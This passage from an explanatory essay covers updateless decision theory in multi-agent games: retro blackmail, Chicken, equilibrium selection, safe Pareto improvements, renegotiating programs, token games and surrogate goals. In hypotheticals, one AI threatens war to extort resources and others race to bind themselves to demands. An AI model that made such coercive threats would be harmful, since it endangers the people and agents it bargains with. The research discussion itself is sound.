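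Soares and Fallenstein support this reply with a harder version of their virus example, called retro blackmail. The researcher predicts the trading program's behavior from its original source code, and the program can rewrite itself only after the researcher has obtained that code. A CDT program will not rewrite itself to refuse, because it treats its choice as independent of what the researcher's copy does. It might even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten that way, since if the virus came, refusing would cost it $150 million and paying the researcher would cost only $100 million.

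Proof-based UDT first looks for a policy that provably leads to the best outcome, in which no virus appears. If the program refuses, the instance in the researcher's prediction refuses too, and the researcher does not release the virus. The program proves this and refuses.

This answers Yudkowsky if the blackmailer is a follower. But some blackmailers may release the virus whatever they predict. If a blackmailer does this with probability *b*, a policy of refusing costs an average of 150*b* million dollars and a policy of paying costs 100 million, so refusing is better only if *b* is below 2/3. An updateless blackmailer has a reason to adopt such a policy, because the program may take it as given and pay. If the program refuses anyway, both lose at least $150 million, so blackmail between two updateless agents is a form of Chicken.

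Yudkowsky's objection is strongest here. The program should not treat the blackmailer's policy as fixed if the blackmailer adopted it only because it expected the program to do so. UDT's formula allows for this, because the blackmailer's reasoning is part of the world program, but it doesn't determine how far back to trace that reasoning. Dai imagined an alien AI that commits to war against any descendant of a CDT program unless the descendant hands over 99% of its resources. The same threat might not benefit the alien AI against a UDT program, but Dai was not sure, because UDT isn't fully specified.

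### What a game theory would have to supply

For updateless agents with different goals, a full game theory would need to provide four things:

1. Beliefs about other updateless agents. For each policy an agent might adopt, the theory must give a probability for each policy of the other agent, which is itself forming beliefs about the first.
2. A solution concept, meaning a condition that tells us which combinations of policies are compatible with good reasoning on both sides. Nash equilibrium won't do as it stands, because it changes one player's policy while holding the other's fixed.
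3. A rule for choosing among the combinations that meet this condition. Agents that apply the rule separately must arrive at the same combination.
4. A treatment of threats. An agent needs to know which commitments to accept as given and which to resist, and what to do if resistance fails.

Whether a decision theory should have to provide all this is debatable. A commenter on Demski's post argued that multiplayer games have no best player, because who does best depends on who else is playing. Another comment pointed out that game theory applies however the players reason, even to lizards with three competing mating strategies. Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone. But when there is only one agent, we can at least say which policy is best *given its uncertainty*, and he wanted something comparable for games.

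Dai wrote in 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that game theory under UDT is generally "more confusing than anything CDT agents have to deal with." CDT agents also face games with several equilibria, but in Chicken a CDT agent only needs to know *p*, the probability that the other driver dares. A UDT agent needs to know how *p* would change with its own policy, and the other driver may be trying to work out the same thing about the UDT agent.

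### Proposals for beliefs and equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues come closest to supplying beliefs and a solution concept. Besides the subjective equilibrium described earlier, they define an "embedded equilibrium", which uses the true similarities between agents instead of each agent's beliefs about them. Their idealized agents can also predict one another consistently, even though each agent's prediction includes the other's predictions. But if two agents have little in common, their moves in Chicken are nearly independent, so both of the equilibria in which one driver swerves should remain, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

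Games between programs that can read each other's code avoid the first requirement, because the people who submit the programs can use ordinary game theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this doesn't address how the agent itself should reason. They also call equilibrium selection important and understudied.

### Making a clash less costly

Other recent proposals leave open who should give way and try to limit the damage if neither does. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If commitments take time to verify, both AIs may commit before either learns of the other's commitment. Each could promise to back down if the demands turn out to be incompatible, but if others expect an AI to back down, they have a reason to demand more.

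Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced a possible remedy in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this is true no matter how the players would otherwise have played. For example, two parties who would have fought over a territory might hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

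DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) apply the idea to programs that can read each other's code in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both clients get 0. If each client expects the other to give way, each will submit a program that insists on that client's favorite slot, and they won't meet.

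A renegotiation program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default strategy.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If both could do better, each program announces a set of improvements that it would accept.
4. If the sets overlap, the programs carry out one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

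An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to reject improvements that raise each player to the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each player, so they can at least meet in slot 3. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of the result, describes this minimum as each player's least preferred trade.

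How much this helps depends on the game. In Chicken, the worst efficient payoff is 1, so if the programs can randomize jointly, each driver is sure of at least 1 instead of risking −9. But in the $10 game, the efficient outcomes include one player taking everything, so the worst efficient payoff is zero, and players who both write 9 may still get nothing. The proof also assumes that each player is certain that others won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. That is a strong assumption, because an updateless agent might adopt a policy of punishing renegotiation to keep its threats frightening.

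### Playing with tokens first

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) proposes that players first play a harmless copy of the game with tokens, after promising to let the result determine their real moves. An outsider such as a court only needs to be able to check afterwards whether they kept the promise. In November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld extended this method to include payments. In their version of Chicken, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0. The second driver always does better by swerving, so nobody would normally concede. But 8 is more than the total of 6 that the drivers can otherwise get, and they can share it:

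| Result with tokens | Payoffs in Chicken | New payoffs | What the drivers actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

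Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged. For example, there is still an equilibrium in which each driver dares with probability 1/6. Both drivers can prefer the new game even if each still believes the other would have swerved, so they don't need to agree on which equilibrium they would have reached.

The extra move is essential here. In ordinary Chicken, the payoffs (5, 1) and (1, 5) each add up to 6, the most the drivers can get between them. A safe improvement has to leave both pairs unchanged, since any payment would make one driver worse off. If a rule multiplies a driver's payoffs by one constant and adds another, it can keep both 5 and 1 the same only by changing nothing, so each driver still loses 9 in a crash. The same argument applies to the $10 game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can overcome this limit in almost any game that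 is not constant-sum by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens. But the players have to find a buyer and bind themselves jointly before they play, which agents that have never communicated can't do.

Safe improvements may also lead agents to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent might ask for more if it expects a clash to be less harmful, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. Other agents may therefore agree to an improvement only if it doesn't raise demands. An updateless agent is especially likely to take the improvement into account, since it chooses its demands and its willingness to renegotiate as parts of one policy.

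One proposal for dealing with threats is for an agent to adopt a "surrogate goal", something of little real importance that it will make concessions to protect, just as it would for the things it values. A blackmailer can then threaten the surrogate and gain as much as before, but carrying out the threat does less harm. CLR's researchers think this arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If so, an agent in a commitment race would have to think of it very early.
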